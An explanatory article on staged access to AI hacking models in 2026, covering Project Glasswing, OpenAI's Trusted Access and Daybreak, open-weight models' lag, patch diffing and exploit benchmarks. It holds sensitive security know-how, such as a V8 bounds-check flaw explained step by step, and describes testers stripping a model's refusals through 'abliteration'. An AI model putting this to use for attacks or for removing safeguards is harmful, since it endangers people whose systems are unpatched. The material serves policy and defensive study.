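# Staged access to AI cyber capabilities: trusted-partner previews, usage credits and open-source funding

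## What is staged access to AI cyber capabilities?

Staged access means giving a capability first to a few selected users and then to wider groups as safeguards or defences improve. Several AI developers now apply it to models that can find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. The defining case began on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, Anthropic gave it to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

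According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. It also provided up to $100 million in usage credits (a prepaid allowance for running the model) and donated $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software.

Anthropic held the model back because, in the preceding weeks, its own staff had used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had done nearly all of this work without a person steering it. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated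 testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* stresses that the model's hacking ability was a by-product of general skill at coding and reasoning, which every other leading developer was also trying to improve. AI companies often issue dire warnings about their own products, and the column raises the suspicion that these can double as marketing. For that reason, the columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, consulted outside experts. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called the project "a big deal, and really necessary". The patches are probably a better answer to the suspicion than any endorsement,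 since OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux all had fixes for the flaws by the day of the announcement.

### From flaw to installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do harm, and an exploit is the code or procedure that uses it to attack a system. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit used to take expertise that few people had, which gave everyone else some protection. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about, or that attackers use before a patch exists, so called because the makers have had zero days to prepare.

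People who find a vulnerability in someone else's software normally follow coordinated disclosure. They report it privately to the maker and publish the details only after a fix or a set time, usually 90 days. The details stay private so that attackers don't learn of the flaw while users are unprotected, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the report. For many of the Mythos findings that still lacked a fix in April, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them in April.

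OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specially trained for security work, to find CVE-2026-15903, a vulnerability in Google's Chrome browser. The flaw was in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. V8 compiles that code to make it faster, and the compiler leaves out safety checks that seem unnecessary. In this case, it left out a check that was needed. When a program converted an undefined value to an integer, the result could be an unexpectedly large number. If the program then used that number as a position in an array (a numbered row of slots in memory), the compiler could assume the position was inside the array and leave out the check for that too. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects, and potentially run code inside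 Chrome's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. V8 has a further barrier around its own memory, and the researchers used the same model to find a second vulnerability that got past it.

The next step was triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real, judging how serious it is and deciding what priority to give the fix. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them privately to Google, which fixed the flaw and assigned it a number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

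After that the patch still had to reach people's computers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* notes that "a vulnerability report does not protect an organization." Chrome downloads updates automatically but switches to the new version only after a restart, and the makers of other browsers that share its code have to issue their own updates. A hospital server or a waterworks controller usually takes longer to update, because someone has to test the patch and find a time to interrupt the service. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to learn where the flaw was, so a machine without the update may be in more danger after the fix comes out than before.

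Chrome is backed by a large company, but much other software depends on open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, use and change. The maintainers, the people responsible for such a project, are often volunteers who lack the time or money to defend it thoroughly, as Anthropic noted in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A private report with a 90-day deadline is much harder for an unpaid maintainer with another job to handle than for Google's security staff, and a model can now produce thousands of such reports.

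### Dual use and control of the model

Cyber capabilities are dual use, meaning they are useful for both defence and attack. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". It could come from a programmer who plans to repair a program or from a thief who has copied someone else's. An AI developer can't tell from the wording which of them is asking, and blocking the request stops both.

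Staged access avoids this problem by taking account of who the user is. OpenAI demonstrated this in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), using a known flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. When a user requested a working exploit, the standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered harmless alternatives, such as a scanner for affected versions. With the settings for verified defenders, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, open only to a small set of vetted defenders, also produced the tool for attacking live targets and tried it on a test service. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

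Staged access requires the developer to keep control of the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can check who those users are, keep records, close accounts and run safety classifiers, which are automated filters that detect and may block prohibited or high-risk use. Records are important enough that OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may limit use of its most permissive models for customers who want it to retain no data.

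An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot then withdraw access, and users can remove the model's safeguards by training it further. A developer can therefore stage access only before publishing the model. Restrictions on a hosted model also become much less useful once an open-weight model of similar ability is available.

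### What the preview, the credits and the grants each do

A trusted-partner preview gives organisations that a developer has chosen and vetted early access to an unreleased model. Anthropic expected its Glasswing partners to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, probe finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage mock attacks on their own systems.

Usage credits let participants run a model without paying for it. AI developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, and searching a large program means feeding the model a lot of code, often many times. Once credits no longer cover their usage, Glasswing participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A bank can absorb that bill more easily than a volunteer project can. But credits only pay for running the developer's own model, so they don't give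 maintainers an income.

Grants pay for the human work of reading each vulnerability report, judging whether it is right, choosing a fix that breaks nothing else, and releasing it. Anthropic gave $4 million to the Apache Software Foundation and, through the Linux Foundation, to two open-source security bodies, to help maintainers cope with the expected reports. Models can do part of this work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches by June, but the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching. In Claude Security, Anthropic's own scanning product, a person must still approve every patch. Given that bottleneck, the April package looks lopsided, with up to $25 in credits, at list price, for every $1 in cash.

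### Precedents before 2026

Developers had staged releases before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Anyone could download each version once it was released, so OpenAI gained time to watch for misuse but could not take a version back.

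In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access to it. In 2022, the researcher Toby Shevlane named this general approach "structured access", where people use a model through an interface that the developer controls, without getting a copy of it.

Both of these mostly aimed to keep a capability from the wrong people. Differential access, a term that policy researchers introduced for AI cyber capabilities in May 2025, means shaping who can use them so that defenders gain more than attackers. The researchers objected that developers based access decisions on harmful uses and seldom asked whether defenders could safely adopt the capability. They proposed three levels of access. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities as widely as possible, even by giving the model away, put medium-risk ones behind identity checks and technical controls, and restrict the most dangerous ones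 to a select few defenders. The choice depends on how capable the model is, how securely a given defender can handle it, and how much the rest of society relies on that defender. In one of their worked examples, which closely resembles Project Glasswing eleven months later, AI developers convene a small trusted group of central defenders to reduce software vulnerabilities.

### The programmes of 2026

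OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, with $10 million in credits, two months before Anthropic launched Glasswing in April. OpenAI released its model, GPT-5.3-Codex, for general use with safeguards, and let people who verified their identity use it for higher-risk security work. Anthropic instead withheld its own model from general use.

The two companies have since moved towards each other. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with dual-use cyber work blocked, while access to its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, stayed limited. An Anthropic manager conceded in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the block would also stop some legitimate security work. Since October, verified individuals as well as organisations have been able to apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for Mythos-class models, which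 are about as capable at cyber tasks as Mythos Preview. OpenAI moved towards tighter access, and in April began to reserve specially trained models for vetted users. The latest, GPT-6 Cyber, is rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's safety framework, up from "High" for its predecessor, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI has also offered the most subsidy, committing $1 billion in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) to access, training and support for defenders with few resources.

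Google joined in the summer with a smaller, cheaper model that partners use inside CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing flaws. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) announced a limited pilot, and six weeks later *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced a larger programme called Fairwind.

| Date (2026) | Programme | Model | Who could use it | Source |
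|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber | GPT-5.3-Codex | General users; higher-risk security work for those who verified their identity | OpenAI |
| 7 April | Anthropic: Project Glasswing | Claude Mythos Preview | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
| 14 April | OpenAI: Trusted Access, new tiers | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | OpenAI |
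| 7 May | OpenAI: limited preview | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure | OpenAI |
| 2 June | Anthropic: Glasswing expansion | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries | Anthropic |
| 21 July | Google: CodeMender pilot (announced) | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners | Popa and Flynn |
| 10 August | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6 Sol (Blue), GPT-5.6-Cyber (Red) | Approved individuals and organisations | OpenAI |
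| 21 August | Anthropic: Claude Security | Claude Mythos 5 | Enterprise customers scanning their own code, without direct use of the model | Anthropic |
| 2 September | Google: Fairwind Program | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | More than 650 partners, including governments and infrastructure operators | Flynn |
| 6 October | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program, three tiers | Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Verified individuals for defensive work; verified organisations also for attack testing | Anthropic |
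| 5 November | OpenAI: Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber | Select Daybreak Red customers, with all approved ones to follow | CNA |

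## Why give defenders access first, and how long does the advantage last?

A model like Mythos Preview can be used for both attack and defense, so a developer that releases it to everyone gives both sides the same tool on the same day. Attackers can then move faster, because they need only one working flaw and can use it at once, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and get it onto millions of machines. Withholding the model from everybody only postpones the problem, because rival developers are building comparable models and some of them publish the weights. The developer therefore gives defenders access first, so they can fix flaws before anything like the model is widely available. Once users have installed a fix, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw, however good their model is.

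Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, connect this head start with what other researchers have called an adaptation buffer, the period between the first demonstration of a dual-use capability and its wide availability, when society can become more resilient. The buffer exists whether or not the developer shares its model with anyone, but staged access gives some defenders a way to use it. Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped to coin the term differential access, also list drawbacks. Useful products reach the market later, outsiders find it harder to check claims about a model they can't try, and some organisations have the capability while others don't.

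### What has to be true

For the head start to prevent attacks, defenders must find the flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. Large programs contain far more flaws than anyone will ever exploit, and fixing one that no attacker would have noticed prevents no attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes a race between the two sides to find the same flaws. In Mosk's data, of the vulnerabilities published since the start of 2024, attackers are known to have exploited only about 1% within three months. The overlap between the two sides is probably largest for memory-safety flaws, such as reading or writing outside an array. A crash confirms a flaw of this kind, so a model can check its own guesses with almost no effort, whether attackers or defenders are using it.

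Administrators also have to install the fixes, and they have good reason to be careful. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Some critical systems also have to be updated in person. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer who writes as jyn considers installing the fixes the hard part, and points out that a patched Linux kernel does not protect a power grid running Windows Server 2012.

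Finally, the advantage depends on attackers not having the same model or a comparable one. Someone could steal the model, or an employee of an approved partner could misuse it. A rival could train its own model on the restricted model's answers, a practice called distillation, which Ee and Kraprayoon consider profoundly difficult to stop. A hostile state could also build a comparable model itself. And a US developer's access restrictions don't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model.

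### An illustration

The following numbers are made up, to show how the parts fit together. Suppose defenders can process 100 flaws a month, each flaw takes two months to get from triage to an installed patch, and attackers obtain a comparable model after six months. A flaw that enters triage in the fifth month will still be open when the attackers catch up, so only the first four months' intake counts:

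(6 − 2) × 100 = 400 flaws closed in time

Extending the head start by two months raises the total to (8 − 2) × 100 = 600. Increasing capacity by 50% has the same effect, (6 − 2) × 150 = 600. Halving the time it takes to get a patch installed gives (6 − 1) × 100 = 500. If attackers get a comparable model after three months, the total drops to 100, and if they get one after two months or less, it is zero.

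The calculation doesn't include how fast the model finds flaws. Once findings arrive faster than people can handle them, people close no more flaws even if the model finds ten times as many. When attackers catch up, another 200 flaws are still in the queue.

The sum also doesn't count attacks prevented. If attackers would have exploited only 1% of the 400 flaws, closing them all prevents about four from being exploited. But that 1% comes mostly from a period when writing an exploit took scarce expertise, so it is probably too low when models write them.

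### A patch is also a clue

Some of the 200 flaws left in the queue are more dangerous than if nobody had touched them, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the mistake. This technique, called patch diffing, used to be slow, specialised work. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. In 2020, the security firm Mandiant analysed 25 N-days, which are publicly disclosed flaws that some machines still have, and found that 16 took a month or more to exploit.

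In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured how far AI shortens that delay. They gave 18 security patches for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine to Claude Mythos Preview. The model had no internet access and got little beyond the changed code, test copies of the engine, the name of the component and a severity rating. It built working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, and for these patches a median of 19 days passed between the public code change and the release that brought the fix to users.

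The test used only the JavaScript engine, so a real attack would also have needed a way out of the browser's sandbox. Windows was a harder test because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. The model still turned 21 Windows patches into eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control, at about $2,000 each. All eight would have been ready before Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations, on its usual timetable, delivered the fix to any machine.

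When Xiao and colleagues published these results in June, Mythos Preview was available only to vetted organisations. By October an open-weight model could do something similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which the research group used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn published but unshipped Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the researchers told GLM-5.3 which version of the browser to attack and let it read the public code changes made since that version's release. Working alone for 12 to 48 hours each time, the model picked out the security fixes, combined several flaws and escaped the sandbox. An attacker could then read files on a victim's computer if the victim visited a web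 page. To escape, the model rediscovered an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after Epoch AI reported it. The same approach failed against Chrome, even after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000.

A programme that produces thousands of patches also gives attackers thousands of clues about the flaws being fixed. The risk is modest while only vetted defenders have a model that can read patches quickly. Once attackers have one too, the weeks between publishing a fix and installing it become the most dangerous part of the process. Epoch AI advised software makers to shorten that gap and to avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine them.

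### How long did the head start last?

On 2 June Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI was already close. Its GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts the sceptics' point that it was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But OpenAI could still refuse requests and close accounts. The head start ends when attackers can use a comparable model, so the most useful evidence on how long it lasts is how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

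The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured the lag in the summer. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks, from ones a technically minded novice could do to expert work, and on simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a simulated company network with about 20 machines, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the gap was narrowing. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such tests, and its networks have no defenders watching for intruders.

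The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar overall figure. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber capabilities resembled those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. But GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview, from April, at building exploits, the skill that had worried Anthropic most. In ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, a model is given 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine, each with the patch that fixed it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4% of the steps towards full control, and Mythos Preview 57.2%. Defenders could therefore infer little from a four-month lag behind February's models about how soon an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, and AISI had warned that its own result could not predict this.

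The next release closed part of the gap. In July the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before it became open-weight. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench but never reached the final step, running code of the attacker's choice. The most capable closed models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that in the firm's own tests of long attacks, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, closed models began to succeed in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed a few months later.

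GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities and considered it capable enough to need a staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Two weeks is very little time to patch anything, and a head start that short closes no flaws in the illustration above.

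Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. Anthropic's researchers also weakened the model's refusals by altering its weights, a method called "abliteration", and it could still do most of its normal tasks. The Flash version runs on hardware that jyn estimates costs between $5,000 and $15,000.

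Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in people distrusting open models, as jyn notes while agreeing with Anthropic's conclusion. But Epoch AI's Firefox experiment independently confirms that GLM-5.3 can produce working attacks. Epoch AI's overall measure is less alarming. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) combines results from several cyber tests and places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

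| Source | Open-weight model | What was compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks; simulated networks | 4 months; almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber score | About 4 months |
| Kumari, reporting Anthropic's tests | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | About 5 months, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview |
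| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Judged by exploit development, Anthropic overestimated how long the advantage would last. It forecast at least until December, but a model that almost anyone could download came close to Mythos Preview by the end of August. The lower end of the forecast looks about right for hacking skill more broadly.

Defenders' head start also depended on when they got access. Many launch partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, which gave them nearly six months. The roughly 150 organisations that joined in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare, had about three months. They had the shortest head start even though such organisations tend to take the longest to install patches and so needed the most time.

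### Slowing the spread in training

In October Moonshot tried another way to delay the spread, one that doesn't depend on controlling access. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related text and vulnerability-research tasks from two stages of training its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept the general coding work. In one stage the model reads large collections of text, and in the other it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The finished model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures.

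Moonshot's curbs made its new Kimi model fail at hacking about twice as often as it otherwise would have, but it was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Much of the skill evidently comes with being good at code, as Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview, and a company that wants to sell a coding model can't remove that. Because the weights are public, users can also try to train the missing material back in. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". An open-weight model that only matched the best closed models would meet that standard, but it would still end their developers' head start.

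Measures like this make comparisons of general capability a poorer guide to the cyber threat. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed frontier in general capability on 3 December. Its lag in hacking is probably longer because of what Moonshot left out. Government policy could also lengthen such lags. A week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities, though the rules were still a draft.

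Other open-weight models remain close behind. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes recent tests in which the evaluation company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight model from DeepSeek met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the model had to get through one company's network to reach another organisation. There, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, against $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model, so an attacker can afford many more attempts with the weaker model.

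Meanwhile, restricted models have continued to improve. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to jyn, and in November the company released the more specialised GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers. Each new restricted model gives defenders in the access programmes another head start on flaws that earlier models missed. They may therefore stay several months ahead for as long as these models keep improving. Defenders outside the programmes face attackers with roughly the capabilities that those inside had last spring.

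Saxe complained in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers were getting near-frontier open models just as most defenders were being kept away from the best closed one. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that these capabilities could no longer be limited to well-meaning users. That conclusion was premature in June, given GLM-5.2's weak results on exploits. Since GLM-5.3, it is much harder to dispute for capabilities at the level of Mythos Preview, which weakens the argument for making defenders wait for them.

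### Could public models already find the flaws?

A more basic objection is that defenders never had much of a head start. The Folio's *Anthropic Built a Superhacker It Cannot Release* (2026) recounts that the security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch of Project Glasswing "very much a PR play by Anthropic". He reported that the security firm AISLE had used "older, cheaper, public models" to replicate the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. If those models could find the flaws, attackers using them could too, and withholding Mythos Preview protected less than it seemed to.

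How much a replication proves depends on how much help the models get. Searching an operating system for an unknown flaw means choosing which of millions of lines of code to examine, and most of what looks suspicious turns out to be harmless. Anyone repeating a published find already knows which program to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. If the researcher also gives the model the faulty passage, the model only has to recognize the flaw, not search for it. To test the objection fairly, researchers would give the older models the whole program without hints and count false alarms as well as correct finds.

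The Folio replies that Mythos Preview added scale and independence. It found thousands of flaws rather than a handful, wrote exploits in hours that experts said would have taken them weeks, and did so for people with no security training. The experiments by Xiao and colleagues help separate the two claims because every model got the same strong hint, the patch itself. With its safeguards switched off, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time, triggered 11 of the 18 Firefox flaws, close to Mythos Preview's 14. But it turned only two of them into working exploits, compared with eight for Mythos Preview, and it built no complete attack on Windows.

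AISLE's result is therefore plausible for locating flaws with help, but it is weak evidence about exploiting them. If cheap models can find the same flaws, restricting the best model gives defenders less of a head start. However, the flaws that Glasswing partners fix are then more likely to be ones that attackers would have found, so fixing them early is more useful.

### Turning access into working defences

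Ee and Kraprayoon accept that early access gives defenders time, but argue that most of it will be wasted unless somebody helps them use it. They compare early access to quarantine in a pandemic. China kept Covid-19 out for two years, but its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon want a cyber-defence equivalent of Operation Warp Speed, the American government programme to develop, mass-produce and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

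Ee and Kraprayoon are most concerned about what they call trailing-edge organisations, such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which run important systems but underinvest in security. These organisations have got by partly because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI attacks remove that protection. Ee and Kraprayoon think market forces won't close this security gap quickly, because security companies see little profit in such a small and fragmented group of customers, and AI developers don't know how facilities such as waterworks operate.

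The programme would start by choosing whom to help first. It could favour organisations with wide reach, such as cloud providers and companies that run security for others, because each can protect thousands of customers at once. Or it could prioritise by the consequences of an attack, beginning with energy, water, transport and communications, and considering how long each would need to recover. Shared components are also a high priority. Mandiant reported that the four most exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in network edge devices, and a single such product may protect many organisations.

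Next, somebody has to turn the model into a tool that these defenders can run, because a hospital can't simply point a hacking model at its equipment. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that national laboratories build digital twins, working software copies of real control systems, so that engineers can test defensive tools without endangering anyone. The US health research agency ARPA-H already funds something similar for hospitals, with more than $40 million for automated tools that find and patch vulnerabilities. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would create a market where none exists. To get the tools into use, public money would pay for engineers to work temporarily inside the organisations, perhaps through a national service scheme.

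This criticism applies less to Project Glasswing than the comparison with quarantine suggests. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw in its own software, a hospital benefits without using an AI model, and far more cheaply than if it scanned the software itself. But the hospital still has to install the patch, and it also runs old or specialised equipment whose makers may not be in any programme. For those machines, the illustration's two months from triage to an installed patch is optimistic.

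Timing is the harder problem, because building a digital twin, proving a tool on it and training staff to supervise the result could easily take years, while the lags measured in 2026 ran from four to seven months. A government that starts this work only after a developer announces a dangerous model will miss that head start and probably the next one. It has to have the engineers and test systems in place beforehand, which means paying for them before it can point to a particular model as the reason.

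## When does a developer decide to restrict a model?

A developer restricts a new model when it decides the model is too good at hacking to release in the ordinary way. It bases that decision on tests of the model's skill and on its judgment of how well it could prevent misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have acted on such evidence very differently. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its written rules didn't require it to, and five months later OpenAI publicly released a model that it had given its highest danger rating.

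### How testers measure hacking skill

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag exercise, which AI developers borrowed from competitions for human hackers. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to break in and read it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete any of the institute's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

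Each exercise tests one skill in isolation, and many are now too easy to measure further improvement in the best models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model solved each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public collection, in all ten attempts.

A real attack takes dozens of steps across several machines, so AISI also builds simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak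 evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

These networks are easier targets than most real ones. They have no active defenders, they lack common security tools, and setting off alarms doesn't count against the model. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. But the test may understate what the model can do, because the model was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. The Decoder reported that AISI has since started building simulations with active defences.

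Neither kind of test measures very well how good a model is at building exploits for heavily protected software. Older benchmarks usually stopped when the model made a program crash, which proves that a flaw is real but gives an attacker little control. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, divided the rest of the work into smaller achievements. For each of its 41 V8 flaws, the benchmark scores a model on 16 of these, in five tiers:

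1. The model gets V8 to run the faulty code.
2. It makes the faulty version crash or misbehave in a way that the repaired version doesn't.
3. It reads and changes memory inside the barrier that V8 keeps around its own data.
4. It gets past that barrier and reads or changes memory anywhere in the process.
5. It takes control of what the processor does next, and runs code of its own choosing.

A program grades the exploits. To test whether an exploit can read memory, the program puts a random number at a random address and has the exploit fetch the number. It runs this check three times, with the memory arranged differently each time, and the exploit has to pass all three. In the main test, 429 submissions contained a fixed address, which the models had guessed or found in an earlier run, and none earned credit.

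Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. None of the eight public models did this in the main test, although GPT-5.5 did it once when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool. ExploitBench gives the model the patch at the start, so it doesn't measure the ability to find flaws. It also leaves out what an attacker has to do afterwards, such as evading security software and making the exploit work on machines whose exact version is unknown.

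*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a broader set of 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an attack that retrieves a hidden flag. A second model then checks that the attack used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54, while no other model succeeded on more than 15.

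For those runs the researchers had switched off standard protections, such as shuffling the locations of code and data in memory. They then switched the protections on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved:

| Target (number of flaws) | Mythos Preview, protections off | Mythos Preview, protections on | GPT-5.5, protections off | GPT-5.5, protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (520) | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
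| V8 (185) | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel (193) | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total (898) | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Engineers developed these protections over decades to make exploits impractical. The protections stopped most of the attacks, but Mythos Preview still got past them on 45 flaws with a single attempt at each.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both appeared in May, too late to inform the decision in April. AISI also published its figures after the announcement, although outside testers had already told Anthropic that an early version had completed a simulated company attack that no other leading model had finished. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that no public benchmark for exploits was hard enough at the time. Anthropic's staff relied mainly on watching the model attack real software.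 They were most concerned by its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those blocks into a complete attack.

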